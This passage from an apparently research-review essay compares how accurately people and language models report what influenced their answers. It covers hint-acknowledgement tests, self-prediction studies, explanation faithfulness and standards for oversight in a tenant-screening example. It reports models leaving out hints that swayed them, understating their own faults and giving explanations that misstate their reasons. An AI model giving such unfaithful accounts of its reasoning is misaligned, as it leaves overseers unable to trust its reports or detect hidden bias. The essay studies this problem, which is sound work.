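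Maier's hint was the brief movement of a cord, which led students to a correct solution, and many of them gave it no attention. The models' hints were sentences or marks that pointed to a wrong answer and stayed in the prompt while the model wrote its explanation. A student had to remember the cord to mention it, while a model could copy the hint from the prompt. But Maier asked his students directly where the idea had come from and followed up with more questions, whereas the models in the main tests had to volunteer the information.

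The experimenters also selected their cases differently. Maier counted everyone who found the solution after a hint, including any students who were about to find it anyway. The researchers who tested models counted only answers that switched to the hinted option.

None of these experiments gave the same questions and hints to people, so there is no human baseline for the models' acknowledgement rates. The nearest human evidence may be the 2025 study in which people said whether anchoring and other biases had affected them. Those researchers scored the answers as correlations, which can't be converted into a percentage of acknowledged hints.

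### Self-descriptions that fit any model

The tests so far concern particular choices or answers, but models, like people, can also be asked to describe how they generally behave. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar measured 12 models on nine sets of tests and asked the models to predict the results. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning.

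One set of tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, broken down by school or university subject. A model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict in which subjects it does this most often. The researchers correlated each model's predictions with its measured behaviour, then averaged the correlations across models and tests. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

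| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With only a description, the models' predictions about AI agents in general matched their own behaviour better than their predictions about themselves did. With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The other models' 0.35 is partly due to averaging several sets of answers, which removes some of the noise. But even without averaging, single models' answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they contained almost nothing specific to the model giving them.

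Some of the poor scores may reflect a bias against admitting faults. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar scored such constant predictions as zero. When they asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, the average correlation rose to 0.22. For harmful behaviours, models given a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

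The three newest base models were not clearly better than the smaller models. On the four sets of tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the newest models. The margin of error for this difference ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so they could be modestly better.

### The parallel with outsiders' guesses

Blandfort and Pawar think that models' self-reports draw on a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. Nisbett and Wilson reached a similar conclusion about people. In their study, people judged a job applicant from a file, and their reports of what had influenced them closely matched observers' guesses.

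In a later human study by Morris and colleagues, people described their own decisions better than observers who had watched every choice. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study showed no such advantage. When given a record of their own past behaviour, the models made predictions that correlated with the new measurements at 0.19, while the predictions Claude Sonnet 4 made from the same records as an outsider correlated at 0.28.

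But Morris and colleagues asked people about a hundred choices they had just made, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast rates across many separate conversations, none of which the models could remember. A person asked whether she would give way more often in arguments about chemistry than in arguments about history might also rely on what people are generally like.

Some of the models also had little distinctive behaviour to describe. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a given model's behaviour at 0.53, better than any self-description did. On a test of ability in different subjects, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. On some tests of models acting as agents, the share was as high as 97%, so failure to predict their own behaviour is stronger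 evidence of poor self-knowledge there.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) borrowed a task from linguistics, asking 21 open models which of two sentences was better English. They compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. Each model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model, such as one that differed only in its random starting point.

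### Explanations that help an observer

Models do better when they explain a particular answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an explanation helps an observer, which is another model, predict the first model's answer to a similar case. For example, the first model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without it.

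The researchers scored explanations by how much they improved the observer's accuracy, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the score is 6 points out of a possible 30, or 20%. The 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

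This is a demanding observer baseline, and the result is evidence that not everything models say about themselves is generic. It doesn't necessarily mean that they monitor their own thinking. A model that gives unusual weight to chest pain when diagnosing may mention chest pain in its explanation for the same reason. Another model with different habits would write a less useful explanation.

The explanations misled every observer in 15.1% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and said that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

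## What makes a comparison between human and machine reports fair?

In a fair comparison, people and models report the same kind of thing, under conditions that make the task about equally hard for both. Researchers often don't match these conditions, and correcting a mismatch can reverse a result. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give an example from linguistics. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

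### Seven conditions to match

Several of these conditions overlap with Newell and Shanks's criteria for testing awareness.

| What should match | A human result that shows why |
|---|---|
| The thing reported | Clarke and colleagues asked people which objects they had looked at, but the answers depended more on which objects they had named |
| The wording and detail of the question | Nisbett and Wilson's students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, but about a third said yes when asked directly whether the pairs had affected them |
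| Delay | When Lagnado and colleagues asked people to rate each cue after every prediction, instead of once at the end, the ratings correlated strongly with the fitted weights |
| Warning beforehand | Marti and colleagues' participants searched 145 ms more slowly when they knew they would have to report their fixations |
| Incentives | Shoppers who expected to receive their chosen tea as a gift noticed 19.6% of swaps, compared with 46.3% for the others |
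| Access to a record of one's behaviour | van Wermeskerken and colleagues found that people could tell their own gaze from someone else's only when the display showed it moving |
| How the researchers selected cases | Clarke and colleagues' participants could pick out their own search path only if the other person had been looking for something else |

The evidence on delay and incentives is the weakest. People who rated the cues after every prediction also had more practice at rating them. The gift rewarded shoppers for choosing, not for reporting accurately, and it made no difference for jam. It is also unclear what would count as an incentive for a model. Firestone (2020) notes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that psychologists reward rodents with water, children with stickers and adults with money because the same reward would not work for all of them.

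The wording of a question can also change the behaviour it asks about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites Fox and colleagues' analysis of 94 studies, which found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task, but that having to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance. Asking a model for an explanation can change its answers too, according to research cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026). If only the models have to explain themselves while they work, the models and the people are not doing the same task.

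### Differences that remain

A model can usually reread its whole input while it writes its report, whereas a person may have forgotten most of what she read. To reduce this difference, an experimenter can let the person keep the text, or ask the model for its report in a new conversation, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* does with models' preferences. But in a new conversation the model has no memory of the earlier one, while a person who hands back the text still remembers some of it.

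Researchers can also delete a passage and rerun a model as if it had never seen that passage, whereas a person will remember the passage and her first answer.

Models have also learned to explain themselves from human explanations. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes an extreme case in which Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves in the video game *Frogger*, then trained a system to attach similar explanations to a game-playing network's moves. The explanations had no direct causal link to the network's decisions, yet people found them more satisfying than more accurate ones. People learn from each other how to explain themselves too, but the explanations they learn are at least about human minds.

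A person has a continuing body and years of experience of her own habits, but a model's developers can change it between tests. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the correlation between a model's reported preferences and those shown by its choices rose from 0.25 at one point in training to 0.83 later, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. A score therefore applies only to the version of the model tested.

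### Arguments about biased comparison

Buckner argues that people often judge machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". The same bias has affected animal research. Some experiments tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, and researchers overlooked how much the setting helped the children. Buckner thinks critics make a similar mistake when they call neural networks "black boxes", as if people could see the causes of their own behaviour. He cites the split-brain and choice blindness experiments against this assumption, and concludes that any fundamental problem in interpreting neural networks also applies to human minds.

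But those experiments don't measure how accurate people's ordinary explanations are. Experts can also underestimate how accurately people report. The decision scientists in Morris and colleagues' study expected people's reports to be much less accurate than they were.

A weak human benchmark can also make a machine look good. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with doctors' replies on Reddit. Raters called 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors'. These ratings are weak evidence of how well doctors answer their own patients. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) propose a framework for measuring human performance more rigorously in comparisons with machines.

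Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Someone who says "I swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone suggests three ways to stop superficial limits on performance from distorting a comparison:

- Give the machine human limits, for example by blurring its images as a human eye would.
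- Give people the machine's limits. Image classifiers sometimes label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the labels available to the machine, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. Researchers had thought that only people suddenly fail to recognise an object when a crucial part of the picture is cropped. Machines did the same once the researchers used crops chosen for machines.

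Some differences remain after this treatment. In one test, people needed six examples to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, while the best image-recognition network of its type was still close to chance after a million. The similarities can also be hard to interpret. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) re-analysed Zhou and Firestone's data with a different statistical approach, though agreement between people and machines was still above chance.

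*CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found a gap between competence and performance. The models' stated confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's did, but the probabilities computed inside the models did so about as well as people's stated confidence. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' accuracy that their stated confidence left out.

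This may excuse the model, but performance is what matters to a reader who has only the report. Buckner adds that competence can be defined in several ways, so people who seem to disagree about what a machine can do may disagree about what should count as competence.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases against models. The first is to treat every failure as a lack of ability, when something incidental to the task may have caused it. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, yet give the wrong answer when asked which is better English. The second is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. They consider the objection that people are the proper standard, because human thought is the only clear example of thought that uses language and models learn from human text. They reply that human abilities are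 a good place to start, but a system need not resemble people to count as competent.

Their argument about failures applies less well to self-reports. A model can know grammar without being able to say which sentence is better, but a test of self-reports measures the ability to say what one relied on. A model might still fail for an incidental reason, such as misunderstanding the question, but researchers can check for this by rewording the question.

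### Errors in the outside measure

Every outside measure has errors. An eye tracker can misplace a fixation, weights fitted to 14 choices are imprecise, and methods of measuring a model's information use can disagree. These errors limit how closely even an accurate report can match the measure, and the limit may be lower for people than for models, or the reverse.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further in their 2026 position paper. They argue that existing tests of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the way a model reached its answer, are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. Many of these tests alter the input and see whether the answer changes. They rely on three assumptions identified by Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think that language models break all three:

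- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. But even a single model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same input.
- A model that decides similarly on similar inputs is reasoning similarly. But removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a change after a deletion may have nothing to do with what the deleted words meant.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still say whether a review is positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion.

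These are good reasons to distrust a single deletion, but researchers can deal with much of the problem by repeating each run, deleting irrelevant text for comparison and using invented facts that the model can't already know. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that a deletion test can reveal a false explanation.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers, a kind of test that the position paper doesn't discuss in detail. They reached the same conclusions when they varied the prompts, which partly answers the worry that small changes in wording could alter the results.

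Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether explanations help people make good decisions, as well as whether they are accurate. They think accuracy is still necessary because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also warn against judging an explanation by how closely it matches one written by a person, since people explain the same decision in different ways.

### Accurate information and accurate explanation

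A report can contain accurate information and still give the wrong explanation. Šekrst and Geld make this point about natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers developed to describe a model's internal states in English. One adapted copy of the model turns a state, a long list of numbers, into a short description. Another copy reconstructs the numbers from the description, and the description scores higher the closer the result is to the original.

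Suppose a description says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the state, so the description might score almost as well if it said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class. To find out what the state does, researchers have to change it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers have done this in some cases. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and altered the model's state to match, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

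Šekrst and Geld draw the same distinction for people, who may accurately describe what they considered but be wrong about why they reached a conclusion. A person's score on one kind of claim therefore shouldn't be the benchmark for a model's score on the other.

### A misleading comparison

Suppose a model reads twelve passages, answers a question and names three passages as the ones it used most. A deletion test then identifies the three passages whose removal changes the answer most. Over many sets of passages, an average of 1.5 of the three passages the model names match those identified by the test.

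Picking three passages at random would be right 25% of the time (3 ÷ 12). Suppose the deletion test itself identifies only 80% of the passages that really mattered most, so that a perfect report would score 80%. The model's normalised score is

(50 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 25 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.45

or about 45% of the way from chance to the ceiling. People scored only 11% when Kok and colleagues asked them where they had looked, so it might seem that the model knows its own focus four times as well as people know theirs.

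But the two scores measure different things. The people reported where their eyes had stopped, while the model reported what had affected its answer. The people also had to remember a three-second search and click on twelve places in a crowded picture, while the model chose three items from a list of twelve that it could reread. Normalising the scores allows for guessing and measurement error, but not for these differences.

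A different human benchmark would reverse the conclusion. In Cash and Oppenheimer's studies of home choices and other decisions, people scored between 0.74 and 0.86 when they reported their attribute weights. Compared with them, the model looks little more than half as accurate. That comparison is no fairer, because those people were describing a whole series of choices and their scores came from correlations.

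The model's normalised score of 45% may also have little to do with self-knowledge. If an observer who saw only the passages and the answer could name the right passages 45% of the time, the model's raw score of 50% would be only five percentage points better. With the observer's score as the baseline instead of chance, the model's normalised score would fall to (50 − 45) ÷ (80 − 45), or about 14%.

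### A matched human test

A fairer test would give people and models the same new task:

1. Write 60 files about imaginary people applying to rent a flat. Each file has twelve short passages on the same twelve topics, such as income, pets and a reference from the last landlord. Choose a favourable or unfavourable version of each passage at random.
2. Ask people and models to rate each applicant from 0 to 100, without telling them that they will have to explain their ratings.
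3. Straight after the last file, ask everyone which three topics affected their ratings most. Use the same words and the same list of topics for people and models, and tell them all that accuracy matters.
4. Fit twelve weights to each participant's ratings, and count how many of the three named topics are among the three with the largest weights, whether positive or negative.
5. Simulate perfect reporters to estimate the ceiling for each participant, since some will rate less consistently than others.
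6. Show the files and ratings to observers, and ask them to name the three topics.

The researchers would not have to make anyone forget a passage, because the passages vary from file to file. They would also have a separate set of weights for each person, which would avoid Smith and Miller's objection to judging individuals by group averages. The model would need to take this test too, because its 50% result came from a different test.

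In the main version, both people and models should have the files and their ratings in front of them when they report. In a second version, people would hand the files back and models would report in a new conversation. This would show how much each group's reports depend on the record, but it wouldn't be a fair comparison, because only the people would remember anything.

If the researchers choose topics that matter to people, models may give most of those topics little weight, and it will be hard to say which three counted most. A pilot study could find topics that clearly affect both people and models. The researchers should then keep every participant who follows the instructions, including those whose reports make no sense.

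Suppose people are right 55% of the time with a ceiling of 85%, for a normalised score of 0.50, and models are right 50% of the time with a ceiling of 80%, for a score of 0.45. Relative to those ceilings, people's and models' reports would be about equally accurate. But if observers were right about people 40% of the time and about models 50% of the time, only people would have described themselves better than observers did.

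Large matched comparisons are already practical. *CogGym* (2026) compared 50 language models with people on the same trials from 258 experiments, although the experiments tested commonsense reasoning, not self-reports.

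## Which level of human accuracy should machine reports of focus be held to?

The right standard depends on what the report is for. A report that someone will act on must be accurate enough for the decision, which may require more than human accuracy. To show that it has special knowledge of itself, a model must describe itself more accurately than an informed observer can.

Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to choose tenants. For each landlord, the model makes 100 choices between pairs of applicants, given nine facts about each applicant, such as income, savings and references. It then reports how much weight it gave each fact. Researchers fit weights to its choices, as Morris and colleagues did for people choosing homes and films. The reported weights correlate with the fitted ones at 0.60 on average across many landlords. An observer, another model that has seen the same applicants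 and choices, estimates the weights with an average correlation of 0.65.

At least five standards could decide whether 0.60 is good enough, and they give conflicting answers.

### Five standards applied to one model

One standard is typical human accuracy on a matched task. Zerilli (2022) defends something close to this in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that a machine that takes over a person's job should normally meet the standards that applied to the person. Its explanations should therefore help us predict its decisions at least as well as people's explanations help us predict theirs. This standard is appealing because it is consistent. An agency that accepted a human letting agent's account of her choices would need a reason to reject an equally accurate account from a model.

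Nobody has a single figure for human accuracy, and Zerilli accepts that it may be impossible to measure. Morris and colleagues measured it for two kinds of choice, but the model passes against their result for films (0.57) and fails against their results for homes (0.80 and 0.86). People may have been more accurate about homes partly because about half of them relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Choosing tenants is a different task from both, so the agency would have to test letting agents on the same applicants before it could say whether the model passed.

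The agency could instead require the accuracy that people reach under favourable conditions. People forget what they were thinking or don't expect to be asked about it. The agency can keep the nine facts in front of the model and question it straight away, so there is little reason to excuse the model for failings that come from human memory. But there is no natural limit to how favourable the conditions could be. Experimenters could add practice, feedback and long interviews, and people would probably keep improving. The film choosers already had the attributes in front of them and knew they should watch how they were choosing, yet they averaged only 0.57. If the agency sets the pass mark at 0.86, the best of the three averages, the model fails badly.

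Of the five standards, only beating an informed observer tests whether the model's report adds anything to what outsiders can work out. The model fails this test, with a correlation of 0.60 against the observer's 0.65. The film choosers pass with a lower correlation, because their observers reached only about 0.32. The choosers' reports explained about five times as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for films, and about twice as much for homes.

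This result depends heavily on the observer, and no report can be more accurate than the fitted weights themselves. A report can also be useful without being more accurate than the observer, since the observer has to study 100 choices for each landlord and the model only has to answer a question. The gap of 0.05 is also small. With nine weights per landlord, the researchers would need about 200 landlords to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from chance, assuming the model and the observer make unrelated errors.

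A fourth approach sets the required accuracy according to the model's use and its risks. A model that suggests films can misreport its reasons fairly often without hurting anyone, but misreports from a model that chooses tenants could hide unlawful discrimination. The agency might therefore accept a correlation of 0.50 for films and demand 0.90 for tenants. Somebody has to pick these numbers, though, and people who bear different risks will pick different ones. A strict pass mark could also exclude a model whose self-reports are more accurate than those of the staff it would replace.

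Correlation may be the wrong measure. Suppose one of the nine facts is the applicant's country of birth, with a fitted weight of 0.3, and the fitted weights on the other eight run from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A model reports those eight weights exactly but gives country of birth as 0. Its report correlates with the fitted weights at 0.95 and passes the agency's test, yet it omits the model's use of country of birth, which is what the agency most needs to know. A better requirement would limit how often the model fails to report using country of birth when it did.

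Finally, the agency could drop the human comparison and report the model's score alongside the chance level and the ceiling. If the ceiling in simulations is 0.80, the model's normalised score is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, and the observer's is 0.81. Human accuracy depends on human memory and attention, and it is not obvious why either should limit what we expect of a machine. But an agency deciding whether to replace its staff with a model has to compare the two. If the staff would score 0.40 on the same test, that is a reason to consider the model, and the agency could not learn this from the model's 0.75 alone.

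| Standard | Pass mark | The model at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human accuracy, using the film result | 0.57 | Passes |
| Typical human accuracy, using the home results | 0.80 and 0.86 | Fails |
| Human accuracy under favourable conditions | 0.86 | Fails |
| Beating an informed observer | 0.65 | Fails |
| Accuracy set by the use (invented marks) | 0.50 for films, 0.90 for tenants | Fails for tenants |
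| No human standard | None | 75% of the ceiling |

### The dispute over double standards

Philosophers have debated whether it is fair to ask more of machines than of people, although they have mostly discussed transparency in general, not the accuracy of self-reports. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued that critics were holding automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard" because they overestimated how transparent people are. A judge explains a sentence by giving the considerations that influenced her. We accept her explanation without asking for an account of her brain activity, although psychologists have shown that such explanations can be wrong.

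Zerilli and his co-authors think a machine should normally have to give the same sort of explanation. For example, a car insurer's program might report that a driver's night-time trips raised her predicted risk and her long experience lowered it. They also think the required transparency should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They reject the objection that machines need a stricter standard because one algorithm can judge millions of people. A supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, they reply, and a larger effect raises the stakes, and therefore the standard, for people and machines alike. They make an exception if machines become much more accurate and less biased than people, in which case they think it would probably be reasonable to hold machines to a higher standard.

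Some evidence suggests that the public applies a double standard by mistake. In an article for the British Psychological Society, the science writer Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. Correcting this belief would remove one reason for asking more of machines, but others could remain.

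Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that we should usually expect more from algorithms than from people, for two reasons. The first starts from the crash of a Boeing 737 Max in which 189 people died. A faulty sensor gave the aircraft's stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high is accurate but leaves out what an engineer needs to know, which is that the design let a single sensor cause a disaster. The second reason is that people can inspect and change the design of an algorithm much more easily than the wiring of a brain, and they are responsible for how they design it.

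Their second reason is that ordinary explanations cannot capture the features some systems use. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing a person would call a reason. An explanation in familiar terms would be only an approximation, and nobody could be sure how close it was.

The aircraft example shows why inspection is necessary, but it does not establish how accurate a self-report should be. If the agency's software recorded missing references as excellent ones, the model might report, with perfect accuracy, that it chose an applicant for her references. The agency would find the fault only by inspecting the software, so a stricter standard for the model's report would not help.

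Zerilli also accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. A medical system might find that patients with asthma recover better from pneumonia. Doctors could know that the system relied on asthma and still not know how to interpret the link. The likely explanation is that hospitals treat these patients more aggressively, so a doctor who took asthma as a sign of low risk could do serious harm.

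Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that a machine may be as transparent as a person but argues that we know less about what its hidden processes might do. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and pursue different goals. Hill argues that a machine could therefore find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas a biased person will be biased in familiar ways. On this view, holding machines to a higher standard is not prejudice, because we should also not trust new kinds of human with our decisions if they were as varied and changed as fast.

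This gives the agency a reason to treat two equally accurate reports differently. If a letting agent and the model both score 0.60, the agency can guess what the letting agent leaves out, such as a liking for people who resemble her, but may have no idea what the model leaves out. Hill does not measure how much people or models vary, and the contrast may be weaker than this suggests. People varied widely in how accurately they reported their weights, and the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested behaved quite alike. But those tests covered known kinds of behaviour, and Hill worries about unknown ones.

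Another reply is that people try to live up to the reasons they give. A letting agent who says she rejected someone for poor references will face criticism if she accepts the next applicant with equally poor ones, so she has a motive to treat references as important from then on. Some philosophers call this mindshaping. Her statement may be wrong about the choice she has just made and still become a good guide to her later ones. The choice blindness experiments give this some support, because people who explained a political answer they had never given were still leaning towards it a week later.

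A program that only explains the decisions of another program cannot influence them in this way. It is less clear whether a language model that explains its own decisions can. The model's stated reason stays in the conversation, where it may affect later answers, and models tend to stick with an answer that the prompt presents as their own. But if the agency starts a new conversation for every landlord, the model's explanation to one landlord will not affect its choice for the next. The agency could test for this influence by comparing the reported weights with the model's later choices as well as its earlier ones.

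### Reports that people rely on for oversight

If the agency wants to catch discrimination, it should not excuse the model for misreporting its reasons because a letting agent would have misreported hers too. An applicant who loses a flat because of her country of birth suffers the same harm either way. If neither the model nor the letting agent can reliably report whether country of birth affected a decision, the agency should check both by other means.

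Zerilli and his co-authors tie the standard to the stakes, so the same strict requirement would apply to the model and the letting agent. But the agency can enforce it more easily on the model. It can rerun the model on thousands of applications after changing only the country of birth, which wouldn't work with a person who remembers the files. Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about feasibility is strongest here. When a check is easy and the possible harm is serious, there is little excuse for relying on the model's own report instead.

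Buckner thinks critics flatter people when they compare them with neural networks, but he also accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. He is concerned only with whether the comparison is fair. He separates what caused a decision from whether the decision was right. Someone overseeing a model usually needs to know both, and an accurate report gives only the cause.

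Zerilli gives an example in which the first answer was enough to expose a bad decision process. Researchers found that an image classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in them. This showed them that its correct answers were no reason to trust it. A plausible explanation based on the shape of the animal's ears would have hidden the problem.

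An explanation can also predict a program's outputs accurately while misstating what information the program uses. Zerilli imagines a program that uses prisoners' age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race, to predict whether they will reoffend. An explanation that cites race could predict the program's scores well, although the program is not given anyone's race. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading but still valuable, because it reveals a real pattern in who gets high scores. Someone trying to correct the program needs to know which information it actually uses, because there is no race data to remove.

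So for oversight, "as accurate as a person" is at best a minimum. The agency can use it to judge whether it would lose information by replacing its staff, but not whether either source is good enough.

### Reports as evidence that a system models its attention

Researchers may also want to know whether a system tracks its own attention. Demanding perfect accuracy here could be a mistake, because people may rely on a simplified model to track theirs.

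*The attention schema theory* (Webb and Graziano, 2015) explains Michael Graziano's theory with the example of a person attending to an apple. Signals from different objects compete in the brain, and the apple's signal wins, suppresses the others and gains more influence over memory and behaviour. This lets the brain process the apple's colour and shape well, but it gives the brain no basis for concluding that it is aware of the apple. According to the theory, that conclusion comes from an internal model of attention, called the attention schema.

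The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* compares the attention schema with the body schema, the brain's internal model of the body. The theory implies that people report what they are conscious of by looking up what the attention schema contains. The schema is sparse because it only has to help control perception and thought, which does not take full detail. For example, a person can keep her attention on an apple without knowing anything about competing signals in her visual system.

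A simplified model of attention can still be right about what matters for control, just as an underground map distorts the distances between stations but puts them in the right order. An attention schema that often confused the apple with the cup beside it would be of little use for directing attention. The theory therefore gives us reason to expect people to be fairly accurate about what they are attending to and vague or wrong about how attention works. It doesn't support the conclusion that a machine with a correlation of 0.60 has a human-like model of its attention and one with 0.95 does not.

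The experiments on gaze partly fit this pattern, since people seemed to know better which letters they had checked than where their eyes had stopped. But ordinary memory of the letters could also explain the difference.

A similar standard for machines would require a system to be right about which passage or object it is concentrating on, but not to describe the underlying calculation. If it listed the exact numbers from that calculation, it would be more accurate than any person, but it might be reading them from a log. Such a report would not be evidence for or against a simplified model, since a system could have both a log and a model.

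The agency's result has little bearing on this question, because attribute weights measure what affected the choices, not what the model attended to. To test for an attention schema, researchers would first have to decide what counts as attention in a language model. The calculation engineers call "attention" is one candidate, but it runs many times in parallel, and there may be no single part of it that corresponds to what the system is concentrating on. Attention schema theory is also only one of several competing theories of consciousness, and even if it is right about people, a machine could report its focus accurately in some other way.

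### Do human-like errors count as evidence?

If people's errors come from a simplified model of attention, a machine that made the same errors might have a similar model. A researcher could, for example, ask a machine which parts of an image it had examined. People tend to claim they looked at whatever they remember, so a machine that did the same would be making a human mistake.

The main objection is that a system trained on human text can copy human errors. People have written many descriptions of what they noticed, what distracted them and why they chose things, and a model can learn to produce similar ones without tracking anything inside itself.

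The human evidence strengthens this objection. The women who rated a job applicant in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment often made much the same errors as observers who had never read her file, which Nisbett and Wilson took as a sign that both groups relied on common beliefs. If shared errors suggested that those women were not introspecting, it would be odd to treat such errors as a sign of introspection in a machine that has read far more about common beliefs than any person.

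Human-like errors are therefore weak evidence on their own. They are more informative when a system that copied people would make a different error from one that tracked its own processing.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with random preferences shows how researchers could separate the two. Suppose they generate Macbeth's choices of flats with a weight of −60 on ceiling height, so that he likes low ceilings. After training on those choices, the model makes choices that fit a weight of −80, a stronger preference than Macbeth's. Most people like high ceilings and would have a weight of about +40.

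| Where the model's report comes from | What it should report |
|---|---|
| The process behind its own choices | About −80 |
| A separate fact that it learned about Macbeth | About −60 |
| That fact, mixed with what people usually like | Somewhere between −60 and +40 |

If the model reports −80, its answer is wrong for the preference that the researchers gave Macbeth but accurate for the model itself. One such answer could be luck, but over hundreds of weights the researchers could see which direction the errors tend to go.

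Even if the answers leaned consistently towards −80, the model might have stored an exaggerated belief about Macbeth and used it both to choose flats and to answer the question. To rule this out, the researchers could interfere with how the model processes ceiling height during some of the choices and ask about each choice just after the model makes it. The answers would change with the interference if they followed the processing, but not if they came from a stored belief.

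Researchers could apply the same idea to focus reports. Suppose a model reads twelve passages, three of which affect its answer, and wrongly names one of the other nine. If its errors are unrelated to its processing, it should name the most heavily processed of those nine in about 11% of cases (1 ÷ 9). If it names that passage in 40% of cases, its errors appear to be related to its processing. But human readers might also expect that passage to matter, perhaps because it is vivid. The useful cases are those in which readers would pick a different passage from the one that internal measurements show was processed most heavily.

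Marti and colleagues' experiment may provide a human precedent, because some false reports of eye movements in it seemed to reflect real shifts of attention. An observer who saw only the letters could not have predicted the delays that came with those reports.

### What errors have revealed about language models

Singh and colleagues have applied both approaches to language models, removing the help that human text provides and looking for revealing errors. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B read short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and had to predict a label for each one, which the researchers had calculated from the model's internal state. It did well when the labels were closely related to whether the action was wrong. The researchers then based the calculation on shuffled moral judgements, so the labels still depended on the model's internal state but were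 no longer related to the statements' meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what the model could have achieved by always giving the most common label.

The model therefore needed no knowledge of its internal state to succeed earlier, since it could have worked from the meaning of the statements. Its later failure is less informative, because the shuffled labels corresponded to an arbitrary pattern in its activity, and a person would probably also fail to report an arbitrary pattern in her neurons. If attention schema theory is right, a self-model contains only what is useful for control, so it would not include such a pattern.

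Another of their experiments shows how errors can distinguish between two explanations when accuracy cannot. Anthropic researchers had found that some Claude models could sometimes detect when an experimenter had altered their internal activity by adding a pattern that represents a concept. A model might do this by monitoring its own state, or it might just detect that something is unusual. Both explanations predict success when the model only has to distinguish an altered state from a normal one.

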